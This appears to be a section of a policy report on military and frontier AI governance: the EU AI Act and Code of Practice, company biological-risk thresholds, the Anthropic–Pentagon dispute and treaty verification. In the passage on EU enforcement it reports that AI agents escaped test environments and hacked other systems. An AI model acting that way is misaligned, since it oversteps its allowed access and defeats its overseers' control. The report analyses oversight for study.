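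Some legislatures have turned parts of the principles into law. Since 2017 France has required its largest companies to publish and carry out plans for preventing serious abuses. The EU adopted a broader directive in 2024 but has since narrowed and delayed it. Even the original directive did not cover the distribution of weapons and dual-use items once a government had authorised their export. A company could therefore rely on its export licence, although licensing officials mainly examine the buyer and the likely use, not how well a product distinguishes soldiers from civilians.

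### Civilian rules that leave out defence

Governments have written several general texts on AI since 2024, and all of these exclude military uses:

| Text | Status | How it treats defence |
|---|---|---|
| General Assembly Resolution 78/265 (2024) | Recommendation | Concerns "artificial intelligence systems in the non-military domain" |
| General Assembly Resolution 79/325 (2025) | Sets up UN bodies | "limited to the non-military domain" |
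| Russian draft resolution (2026) | Recommendation, awaiting a final vote | Covers only non-military uses |
| Council of Europe AI convention (2024) | Treaty | "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope" |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Binding in the EU | Excludes systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" |

The United States proposed Resolution 78/265, which encourages safe and trustworthy AI for economic development, and the UN General Assembly adopted it without a vote. The Assembly's Resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. An earlier draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), stated only that the resolution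 focused on non-military AI. The final text also limits the Panel's and the Dialogue's activities to non-military AI, so neither body can take up military AI on its own initiative.

The Panel's members serve for three years, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. They write an annual report that should be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The military exclusion probably does not stop them from studying whether a public chatbot could help a terrorist make a pathogen, since that is not a military use in the ordinary sense. Such a study would also help the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention.

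The Dialogue brings governments, companies and others together for up to two days a year, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Its topics include human oversight and open AI models. Both bodies need the Assembly's renewed support when it reviews its digital policy in the session that starts in September 2027.

Russia's draft, which the Second Committee approved in November 2026, supports the work of the same two bodies. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which draws on the UN's press release, gives 47 abstentions, not the 42 in Russian reports. Ireland, speaking for the EU, objected that the draft tried to influence the digital policy review before the review had properly begun. The United States thought the draft favoured particular technologies, and Britain pointed to the lack of consensus. None of the reported objections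 concerned the exclusion of military AI, which seems to be one of the few things both sides accept.

The Council of Europe (2024) convention on AI, human rights and democracy is a treaty, but it is no stricter on this point. It excludes defence and lets each party exempt activities that protect national security, as long as those activities respect international law. According to Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024), the national security exemption applies regardless of the type of organisation doing the work, so it can cover a private contractor.

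For ordinary companies, the convention requires each party to "address risks and impacts" and to declare how it will do so. A party can apply the convention's principles to them or take "other appropriate measures". According to the Council of Europe's official commentary (2024), existing laws, and even non-binding guidance, may be enough. One party could therefore regulate its AI companies strictly while another does little more than publish advice.

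### What governs a civilian model that an army adopts?

If a company sells a general-purpose model to the public in Europe and an air force uses it to sort drone images and suggest targets, the EU AI Act does not cover the air force's system. Recital 24, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, confirms this for civilian systems that armies use "with or without modification". If a company markets one system for both civilian and military purposes, the Act applies to that system, but the army's own use remains excluded.

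The company's duties for the underlying model should continue, because it still sells that model to the public. It is less clear whether they also cover a version made only for the air force. The exclusion in the European Union's *Article 2* refers to "AI systems", while the strictest duties fall on developers of "models". The article's paragraphs on research mention systems and models separately, so a lawyer could argue that lawmakers deliberately kept military models under the law. But a model used only for defence is probably excluded too, because the EU's founding treaty leaves national security to its member states.

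Military and civilian uses can also be hard to tell apart. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* points out that national security, which the Act excludes, is hard to separate from public security, which it covers. A spy agency and the police could use the same tool to search intercepted messages for terrorists, but only the police would have to follow the Act.

The recital justifies the military exclusion partly by calling public international law the "more appropriate legal framework" for lethal force. This is a good reason to keep EU regulators out of decisions about attacks. It is a less convincing reason to exempt decisions a company makes years earlier, because IHL regulates the parties to a conflict and the people who fight, and has no rules on how a vendor should select training data or measure errors.

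In the example, the air force must obey IHL when it attacks, and must first review the system's legality if Article 36 applies to it. The company must honour its contract and any export licence, and its staff must not knowingly help commit war crimes. No rule makes the company test how well its civilian model recognises a school from the air, so perhaps nobody will run that test unless the air force asks for it.

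### What the EU requires of the most capable models

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models apply to any company that offers such models in the EU, wherever it is based. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

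A Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary, but companies that decline must still show in some other way that they comply with the duties.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code makes companies assess four risks for every such model:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
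- loss of human control over the model
- help with large-scale cyberattacks
- manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

For each of these, the company defines levels of risk in terms of what the model can do. The levels must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. The company then tests the model, adds a safety margin for errors in the tests, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. It may "only proceed" with development, sale or use if the risk is acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and if necessary withhold the model or withdraw it from the market. Before a release, the company sends the Commission's AI Office a report justifying its decision.

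Signatories to the Code also keep a register of every device that stores model weights, encrypt the files and limit who can open them. Resolution 1540 would require roughly the same measures if it covered weights. At a minimum, companies must plan for thieves as capable as ten professional hackers with several months and €1 million. They must also consider other attackers they expect. The Code does not expressly require protection against a foreign intelligence service, the threat that worried the US Commerce Department in June 2026.

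A company does not need to meet these security commitments for a model that is less capable than one anybody can download. This makes sense for a single company, since thieves would gain little from stealing a weaker model. But when a developer releases a very capable open model, the Code's security commitments no longer apply to any weaker model, including those of its competitors. The Code does not forbid open releases, though it mentions delaying them as one possible safeguard.

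Few companies face the strictest duties so far. The experts who chaired the drafting of the chapter assumed these duties would apply to 5 to 15 developers, but warned that hundreds of models might pass the computing threshold within a few years. They wanted the Commission to raise the threshold so that the AI Office could focus on the most advanced models.

### Signatories and enforcement

When the Commission announced the first signatories in August 2025, Kroet (2025) counted 26. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* now lists 21, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and notes that some signatures may take time to appear. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and no major Chinese developer is listed, although Chinese companies make the best openly released models.

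The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information and access to a model, require a company to reduce a risk, and have a model restricted or withdrawn. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks these powers among the most far-reaching that any government claims over advanced AI.

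According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the EU's AI Office prefers to start with technical talks and uses formal powers when talks are not enough. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that developers generally have until August 2027 to bring models they put on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

The Commission may soon open its first formal cases. On 4 December 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that it planned to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. The Act exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, and some lawyers think the exemption covers these incidents. If they are right, the Commission's new powers would be weakest while a company is still testing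 a model, even though the model can already do damage then.

### The Seoul commitments

Companies had made similar promises before the Code existed. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, which was separate from that year's REAIM summit in the same city, 16 companies accepted the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, and four more joined later. Each company promised to define thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable without adequate safeguards. Each also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

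Meta and the Chinese company Zhipu AI signed the Seoul commitments but not the EU's Code. However, no regulator enforces the Seoul commitments, and some companies missed the February 2025 deadline for publishing their safety frameworks.

A company can also rewrite its own framework. In February 2026, Time reported, Anthropic dropped its promise to hold back a model whenever it could not guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Anthropic argued that pausing alone would achieve little while competitors went ahead. The argument has some merit, since customers could move to a less careful company. For the same reason, a rule that binds all competitors would be more effective than separate promises. The EU's duties apply to all of them, but only if they sell in Europe.

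### How much biological help is too much?

The Code leaves each company to decide when a model has become dangerous. It describes the risk as "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors", or significantly increasing the harm they could do, but does not put a number on "significantly". The leading American developers have written more specific definitions. Anthropic publishes its definitions in its safety policy and in the system card for each model, OpenAI in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and Google DeepMind in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025).

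| Text | Who would receive the help | What crosses the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Malicious actors in general | "Significantly" lower barriers or greater harm; the company sets the levels |
| Anthropic, lower threshold | People with basic technical training | Significant help with known chemical or biological weapons |
| Anthropic, higher threshold | Capable groups with expert support | Significant help with novel weapons |
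| OpenAI, "High" | Novices with basic relevant training | Meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, with known threats |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | Experts | Help with a highly dangerous new threat, or a model that can do the whole job without people |
| Google DeepMind | Actors with few or moderate resources | Additional expected harm on a severe scale |

Anthropic and OpenAI separate known weapons from new ones, because known weapons mostly require practical skill while new ones require scientific discovery. A model might help a novice follow an established method long before it could help an expert invent something worse. Google DeepMind's wording focuses on the resulting harm, which is closer to governments' concerns but harder to measure in a laboratory.

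The choice of baseline matters as much as the definition. Suppose 4 in 100 novices could complete a difficult laboratory task with the tools of 2021, 8 with today's search engines and free chatbots, and 12 with a new model. The new model would triple the success rate compared with 2021 but raise it by only half compared with today. If companies always used the most recent baseline, each new model might look like a small step, even if the industry as a whole had advanced a long way. OpenAI's fixed date avoids this problem, but it could lead the company to restrict a model that adds almost nothing to what people can already download.

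### What the tests measure

Much of the evidence comes from tests on paper or on a screen. In May 2025 Anthropic described a trial in which people without specialist expertise wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Experts gave an average score of 25% to plans from participants who had only the internet, and 63% to plans from those who also used the model Claude Opus 4. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for helping people with basic training, so it introduced stricter safeguards. The trial did not test whether anyone could carry out a plan.

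*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested the practical skill of 153 novices on real laboratory tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus. Some participants could use the leading AI models of mid-2025, while the others had only the internet. Four people in the AI group (about 5%) completed the core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (about 7%), a difference that was not statistically significant.

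This result is reassuring, but the trial was too small to be conclusive. If AI had doubled the completion rate, about ten people in the AI group would have finished instead of five, and with groups of this size even that difference could easily have arisen by chance. Pooling the results for the separate tasks gave an estimate that AI multiplied the chance of success by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a moderate disadvantage) to 2.62 (a large benefit). Participants with AI also tended to get further through the individual steps.

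The trial also used models that are now well out of date. It can be read as a measurement of how much practical help novices got in the summer of 2025, and as a warning that high scores on written tests may exaggerate that help. It provides little evidence about experts, who already have the practical skill the novices lacked and might benefit more from a model's scientific knowledge.

Anthropic's 2026 system cards reflect this uncertainty. In September's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5*, the company treated the model as having reached the lower threshold, for known weapons. In November it judged that the more capable Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, for novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. A safety margin helps only if a model's abilities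 grow gradually enough that the company can test them before they exceed the margin.

Safeguards that treat uncertain cases as dangerous can also block a vaccine researcher's legitimate question. The Code therefore encourages companies to reduce biological risks without unduly weakening a model's value for medicine. Anthropic has responded by offering one underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.2 is available to the public with strong safeguards on biology, while biomedical organisations can apply for Mythos 5.2. This resembles the supervised access that a government institute could offer for its vaccine-design model, except that a company decides who qualifies.

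The company also writes the definition, pays for the tests and loses money if it finds a serious danger. The Code therefore normally requires independent outside evaluators as well, and considers 20 working days a suitable period for most tests. A company may proceed without them if it searched early, found nobody qualified and takes the extra uncertainty into account.

### Can a company set limits for an army?

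Anthropic's terms barred customers from using Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In early 2026 the Pentagon, which was already using Claude on classified networks, insisted on being able to use it for any lawful purpose. Anthropic asked for assurances on its two exceptions, but the government refused to accept any restrictions. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a firm out of defence work.

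Hours later, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. The company said the agreement ruled out similar uses, but it also accepted use for all lawful purposes, so the agreement's protection depended heavily on what the law already prohibited. That protection is uncertain for autonomous weapons, because the United States denies that human control is a separate legal duty.

Anthropic challenged the Pentagon's decision in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* that the courts reached opposite results. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that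 Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

The government has a serious argument in principle, because voters can remove a president but not a company's board, and a military that depends on a vendor's approval could lose a tool during an operation. Anthropic denied in court that it could switch off or alter Claude once it was running on the government's classified systems. Anthropic could also point out that the Pentagon was free to buy from another company, as it did, without punishing Anthropic for refusing its terms.

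The appeals court's reasoning could affect other developers. Any company that updates its model, or trains it to refuse certain requests, has some influence over the model's behavior. If that influence is enough to make a vendor a security risk, a company that promises to build safeguards into its products may be giving the government a reason to exclude it. The EU's Code could require the same safeguards when the company sells the model to civilians.

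The Guiding Principles would have supported Anthropic's conduct, since they expect a company that sees a risk of abuse to use its leverage and be prepared to end the relationship. But they are voluntary and gave the company no defence in an American court. International law was also little help, because no treaty forbids the autonomous weapons Anthropic had in mind or obliges a state to respect a supplier's conditions.

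Anthropic's limits were also narrower than they might seem from the dispute. The war with Iran began the day after Trump's order, which gave the Pentagon six months to phase Claude out. US forces used Claude through Maven to rank targets, and officers formally approved the strikes, so neither of Anthropic's two exceptions would have prevented this use even if the Pentagon had accepted both.

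## How is compliance checked?

The chemical weapons ban has its own inspectors, who visit sites and compare what they find with what governments declared. The biological weapons ban and Resolution 1540 depend mostly on governments' own reports. The UN resolutions and voluntary declarations on military AI have no checks.

| Instrument | What states report | Who can investigate | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
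| Chemical Weapons Convention | Compulsory declarations | OPCW inspectors | All declared stockpiles destroyed by 2023 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Voluntary yearly reports | Security Council; UN Secretary-General, for alleged use only | About 100 of more than 180 parties report |
| Resolution 1540 | National reports on laws and controls | Nobody | More than 180 of 193 UN members have reported at least once |
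| Weapon reviews under Article 36 | Nothing | Nobody | Fewer than 20 states known to conduct them |
| UN resolutions and declarations on military AI | Nothing compulsory | Nobody | None |

### Inspectors for chemical weapons

Each party to the Chemical Weapons Convention must declare its chemical weapons and the plants that make or use certain chemicals. In July 2023, inspectors from the OPCW, the treaty's organisation, confirmed that all of the more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons had been destroyed. Before the pandemic, they also made about 240 visits a year to ordinary chemical plants.

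A party that suspects another of a violation can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site at short notice. The OPCW's Executive Council can block the inspection only by a three-quarters vote of its members within 12 hours. No party has demanded one, perhaps because a mistaken accuser would look foolish and could expect a demand in return.

The system works best on what a state admits to having. In October 2026 the UK Foreign Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* welcomed the destruction of 42 munitions from the programme of Syria's former Assad government. They were destroyed that August, 13 years after Syria joined the treaty and promised to give up its chemical weapons.

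Identifying who used a chemical weapon is harder than detecting the chemical. According to the UK government's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, Ukraine published a national report in November 2026 concluding that Russia uses riot control agents on the battlefield, which the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids. OPCW staff confirmed that the report's methods met OPCW standards. Britain wants the OPCW itself to identify those responsible, and has to ask other parties to support this.

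Industrial declarations under the Chemical Weapons Convention cover chemicals and plants, so a company has no reason to list an AI model that designs new compounds. An inspector might find an unexplained chemical in a storeroom but would rarely look at the software that suggested it. Britain wants the convention's parties to update verification to account for new technology, partly through their 2028 review conference.

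### What the biological weapons ban has instead

Parties to the BWC agreed in 1986 to exchange yearly reports, known as confidence-building measures, on matters such as high-security laboratories, vaccine plants and unusual outbreaks of disease. About 70 parties a year sent a report in the mid-2010s, and about 100 have done so recently, which is just over half the members. Nobody checks the reports. In a paper for the BWC Working Group, the United States wrote that they "do not constitute verification" and only promote transparency.

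Article V of the Biological Weapons Convention lets a party that suspects a problem call a meeting to discuss it. Cuba did so in 1997, when it accused the United States of spreading a crop pest. Russia did so in 2022, when it claimed the United States was running biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine. Delegations from 89 countries attended Russia's meeting, according to Ukrinform's *U.S., Ukraine debunk Russian lies about bio-labs*, and the United States and Ukraine gave detailed presentations in reply. The parties reached no joint finding.

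Russia then used Article VI, which lets a party complain to the Security Council, and proposed a draft resolution to set up a commission to investigate. Russia and China voted for it, France, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against it, and the other ten members abstained. The accusation was baseless, but any of the five permanent members could also veto an inquiry into a sound accusation against it.

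The UN Secretary-General can also send experts to investigate, without the Council's permission, if a member state reports a chemical or biological attack. UN investigators sent to Syria under this mechanism in 2013 found that someone had used the nerve agent sarin near Damascus. The mechanism has so far dealt only with alleged chemical attacks. It covers only the use of these weapons, so the Secretary-General could not use it to investigate a government for designing a pathogen on a computer.

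Sputnik's *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026) reported that 18 states, including China and Iran, asked the Secretary-General in October 2026 to review the mechanism's 1989 rules. A review has some merit because the rules are older than modern genetic sequencing, although experts updated the technical annexes in 2007. But it could weaken the mechanism if it gave the Security Council a say over when investigations start.

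### Resolution 1540 and the law of war

Resolution 1540 calls on states to report on the laws and controls they have adopted. More than 180 have done so at least once, though many reports are years old. A Security Council committee compares these reports with the resolution's requirements and can visit a country that invites it, but it has no inspectors. If a government reported a strong export law but never enforced it, the committee would be unlikely to learn this from the report.

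Reviews of new weapons under Article 36 are even less visible, because states have no duty to publish the results or even to say that a review took place. A few governments describe their procedures, but outsiders almost never learn why a particular system passed. Additional Protocol I provides for a fact-finding commission that can examine alleged serious breaches. It can act only if both sides have accepted its authority or consent to the inquiry, and no two warring states have used it for this purpose.

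### Why the talks collapsed in 2001

The BWC nearly acquired a compliance system like the Chemical Weapons Convention's. In 1992 Russia admitted that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty for years, and in 1994 the parties created the Ad Hoc Group to write a protocol on compliance. The group's 1997 draft proposed that each state send declarations to a future organisation within 60 days of joining. Governments had not yet accepted the word "verification", the organisation or the deadline, so the draft put all three in square brackets. By 2001 the chair had a compromise text that combined declarations, visits to declared sites and investigations on request.

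The United States rejected the protocol that July and said that no redrafting would help. It argued that the protocol would not catch violators, because a plant that grows bacteria for vaccines looks much like one that grows them for weapons, and a careful violator would work at an undeclared site. It also feared that visits would expose its biological defence work and drug companies' trade secrets, and that the talks would weaken export controls.

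Supporters replied that some checking was better than none, and that having to hide from inspectors would make violations more expensive and riskier. They gained another argument in September 2001, when journalists revealed that the CIA had secretly built a copy of a Soviet biological bomblet to study it. The US government considered this work defensive, but a foreign observer had no way to confirm that.

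Because the group worked by consensus, the American refusal ended the negotiation. Other governments also objected to the text, for example on export controls, so the talks might have failed anyway. Nobody has formally abolished the group. The BWC Working Group's 2025 draft proposes a new body to do similar work but includes a sentence preserving the old mandate.

### Trump's proposal for AI verification

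In September 2025 President Trump told the General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This surprised specialists after more than two decades of American reluctance. A month later, in a statement to the First Committee, the United States (2025) invited other countries to help develop "trustworthy 21st century tools" for enforcement, verification and implementation, but did not describe any.

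Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno gave the fullest explanation at a lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December 2025. According to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, an account by a sceptical specialist who attended, he proposed using AI to help governments fill in their yearly reports, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains, detect outbreaks early, trace their source and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He said AI might "possibly support eventual verification measures". He returned to verification at the end of his speech but did not connect it to AI.

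American officials did not say who would run the system, who would see the data or what would follow an alert. According to The Trench, they sidestepped a campaigner's questions about how to test such a system and keep confidence in it. They submitted no working paper. When the Working Group met in August 2026, the only paper it had received for the session came from Iran.

### Which data would it use?

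The easiest way to start checking compliance is to use what governments and scientists already publish. The Georgetown Security Studies Review describes software that would read the parties' yearly reports in many languages, compare them with public and commercial data, and point out gaps. If a country reported no high-security laboratories but its scientists published papers from one, the software could flag the discrepancy so that others could ask about it. This method requires no visits or new treaty. It works badly for parties that send no report, and it favours closed countries, whose scientists publish less.

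Laboratory records would provide more information. SIPRI (2026) notes that these records are increasingly digital, and are larger and more detailed than the old paper ones. It suggests that AI, together with shared ledgers that make later changes visible, could strengthen laboratory oversight, export controls and reporting. But the companies and governments that hold the records would have to hand them over, and worries about trade secrets and defence work contributed to the failure of the 2001 protocol. Software can reduce the number of people who see a secret, but people would still have to trust the software and its operator.

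A state could also feed the system false records. A weapons programme that used a model to design a pathogen might leave no purchase orders or publications until late in the work, so the data listed so far would not reveal it.

### What a false alarm would mean

Few states violate the BWC. The United States has accused Russia and North Korea of running offensive programmes and has voiced concerns about China and Iran. Suppose that 5 of 185 parties are violators, and that a system flags 80% of violators and 10% of the other states each year. It would flag 4 violators and 18 innocent states, so more than four in five alerts would be false. If the false alerts fell at random each year, about 74 of the 180 innocent states would receive at least one within five years.

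For half the alerts to be correct, the system could wrongly flag only about one in 45 innocent states. Engineers would struggle to demonstrate that accuracy because they have only a handful of known programmes, such as the Soviet and Iraqi ones, to train and test it on. Those programmes also predate modern biotechnology.

The same numbers look better if the alerts only guide inspectors. A list of 22 countries that contains 4 of the 5 violators is a good place to start, and a small team could work through it in a year or two. The BWC has no such team, so each alert would immediately become a political dispute. Russia's claims about Ukrainian laboratories suggest how governments might use an alert about a rival. The absence of an alert would be only modestly reassuring, since one of the 163 unflagged states would still be a violator.

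### How other states responded

Fluegel (2025) reports in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* that Russia called it "brilliant" when Trump proposed using AI to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). The praise carried little risk for Russia because it committed nobody to a particular system, and in December Russia blocked the agenda of the BWC parties' annual meeting. According to Fluegel, experts disagree about how useful AI would be, and none expects it to solve the verification problem alone. He advises governments to use the speech as a political opening to win American support for better reporting and for sharing technology with poorer countries.

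In *Statement on Biological Weapons*, written for civil society groups at the First Committee, Lentzos (2025) likewise saw an opportunity to modernise the treaty and a responsibility to do so in a way that builds confidence. Guthrie, writing for CBW Events, thought DiNanno's presence in Geneva showed high-level political attention, though many aspects of the plan remained unresolved.

The United States has been more cautious in the negotiations than in the speech. In February 2026, CBW Events reports, it proposed limiting discussion of verification to Articles I and II of the BWC, which ban biological weapons and require their destruction. Many delegations objected that other articles also contain prohibitions, and some wanted verification to cover the right to peaceful exchange too. In August the United States questioned the words "legally-binding". Without a legal duty to supply data, a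 verification system would have to rely on public or volunteered data.

### Where the Working Group stands

Delegates agree that the Tenth Review Conference, in 2027, should create a new group on compliance and verification, open to all parties. Under the October 2025 draft, the group would study compulsory declarations, on-site and off-site checks, rapid investigations and a possible permanent organisation. It would meet for perhaps 20 days a year and report by the Eleventh Review Conference, due in 2032. The parties would still have to adopt any verification measures the group develops.

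On 21 August 2026 the delegates settled most of the remaining wording on what the group may discuss. According to the United Nations transcript, the Dutch facilitator based the compromise on Article I, with separate items for prohibited activities, for agents and toxins, and for equipment and means of delivery. The new group would therefore face the unsettled question of whether a design model falls under Article I. If it does not, the group would most naturally discuss a state's use of one under the item on prohibited activities.

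Governments still disagree about whether every verification measure must be legally binding. Some insist that voluntary verification cannot work, while others would combine a binding core with voluntary additions. They have also not settled how far the new bodies must decide by consensus, which would let a suspected state block action. The BWC Working Group draft also includes more modest reforms. States that struggle with the yearly reports could submit them in stages, volunteers could try out verification measures with industry, and the treaty's support unit would grow from four people to seven.

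At their annual meeting from 14 to 16 December 2026, right after the group's last session, the parties are due to set the dates of the review conference. The chair, Frederico Meyer, has asked whether the conference could put some decisions into effect immediately instead of starting another five-year process. In 2025 he told the Indian news agency ANI that the "biggest gap" in controlling biological weapons was the international situation.

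Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 review conference, warned in August that the process "risks imploding" without agreement, according to CBW Events. Even if governments reach one, NTI points out that new bodies will matter only if governments have the money, expertise and political support to use them.

### Why military AI is harder to verify

Compliance is harder to check for military AI than for missiles, because inspectors can count missiles and satellites can photograph their silos. A targeting program is a file that an army can copy to a thousand drones overnight, and a technician could change it after an inspector approved it without the inspector knowing.

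Autonomy also can't be seen from a weapon's exterior. A drone that waits for an operator's approval may have the same airframe, camera and processor as one that attacks on its own, and differ only in a single software setting. Watching the drones in flight may not reveal the difference either. A drone that keeps attacking after the enemy jams its radio link may have chosen the target itself, or it may be homing in on a tank that its operator picked a minute earlier.

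Examining the code would reveal more, but few armies would allow it, because an enemy who understood how a weapon recognises targets could learn to deceive it. Even with access, inspectors might learn that an operator must press a button before each strike, but not whether the operator has two seconds or ten minutes to do so.

Limits on how long a weapon can stay in the air and how far it can travel would be easier to check than a requirement for "control and human judgment", because flight time and range are easier to observe. Captured weapons also provide evidence. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence reported finding a commercial AI processor in a Russian drone that could search for targets by itself.

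### What states could do instead

Most current proposals aim at building confidence between governments, which asks less of them than verification does.

| Measure | What others could learn | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Whether a government calls an event an accident | Whether that is true |
| Logs of each attack | Which software ran, what it proposed and how long a person took to decide | Anything the army never recorded |
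| Exchanges on testing | How an army measures errors | Whether it fields the system it tested |
| Published review procedures | Who checks a new weapon and against which rules | The result for a particular weapon |

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 on rules to prevent incidents between their navies, and officers from both sides met regularly to discuss close calls. The AI incident channel that China and the United States announced in September 2026 could work in a similar way. If an autonomous boat rammed a foreign ship, a quick call might stop the other side from treating it as an attack. But a call helps only if the other side takes it, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined to speak to his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

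Logs are the most useful of these measures for enforcing the law of war. A good log of the strike on the school in Minab would show whether Maven proposed the target, how old its data were and how long an officer looked at the data. The army that holds a log can edit it, but it could make later edits detectable by depositing a digital fingerprint of each day's log with a neutral body. The fingerprint is a short code that reveals nothing about the log's contents but no longer matches if anyone alters the file. Investigators who later obtained the log could tell whether it had been altered since the deposit, though not whether it was complete.

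An army could fingerprint its software after a legal review, and inspectors could compare that fingerprint with one taken from a fielded weapon. A match would show that nobody had changed the program since the review, but not that the review was any good. The method would be of little use for systems that keep learning after deployment.

Exchanges on testing are easier to arrange because they need not involve a real weapon. Engineers from two armies could run their methods on the same set of public images and compare the error rates. The A Coruña declaration encourages audit trails and incident reports, but its endorsers have no duty to show them to one another.

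### Are rules worth having if nobody can check them?

Sceptics argue that an unverifiable rule restrains only the countries that choose to obey it. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme, while countries that obeyed gave up a weapon their rival kept. Weak checks could make this worse by making violators appear compliant. *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (Lewis, 2026) dismisses calls for an international agreement against using AI to make biological weapons as "disconnected from reality".

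The Soviet case is the strongest evidence for this view, but it does not show that the treaty was useless. The treaty should be compared with a world in which every government could build such weapons openly. CBW Events credits the BWC with a major part in keeping biological weapons from spreading as widely as many commentators had feared. A government that must hide its programme may also have to keep it small, and it risks having defectors reveal it.

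Checks can be useful without being perfect. Chemical inspections did not prevent attacks in Syria or the poisoning in Salisbury, but laboratories could identify the agents, and other governments used the evidence to justify sanctions and expulsions. For biology, practice inspections like those in the Working Group's draft could show how often inspectors mistake a vaccine plant for a weapons site, which governments have argued about since the 1990s with little data.

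Nobody could certify in advance that a state has no autonomous weapons, so a treaty limiting them would have to work more like the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, which has no inspectors. Armies have mostly complied with that ban, probably because the lasers were of little use to them and they did not want their own soldiers blinded. Autonomous weapons are much more useful, so states would be more tempted to cheat, and a state that suspected its enemy of cheating might stop complying too. Captured drones and sealed logs could help to show whether such a suspicion was justified, but usually only after an attack.
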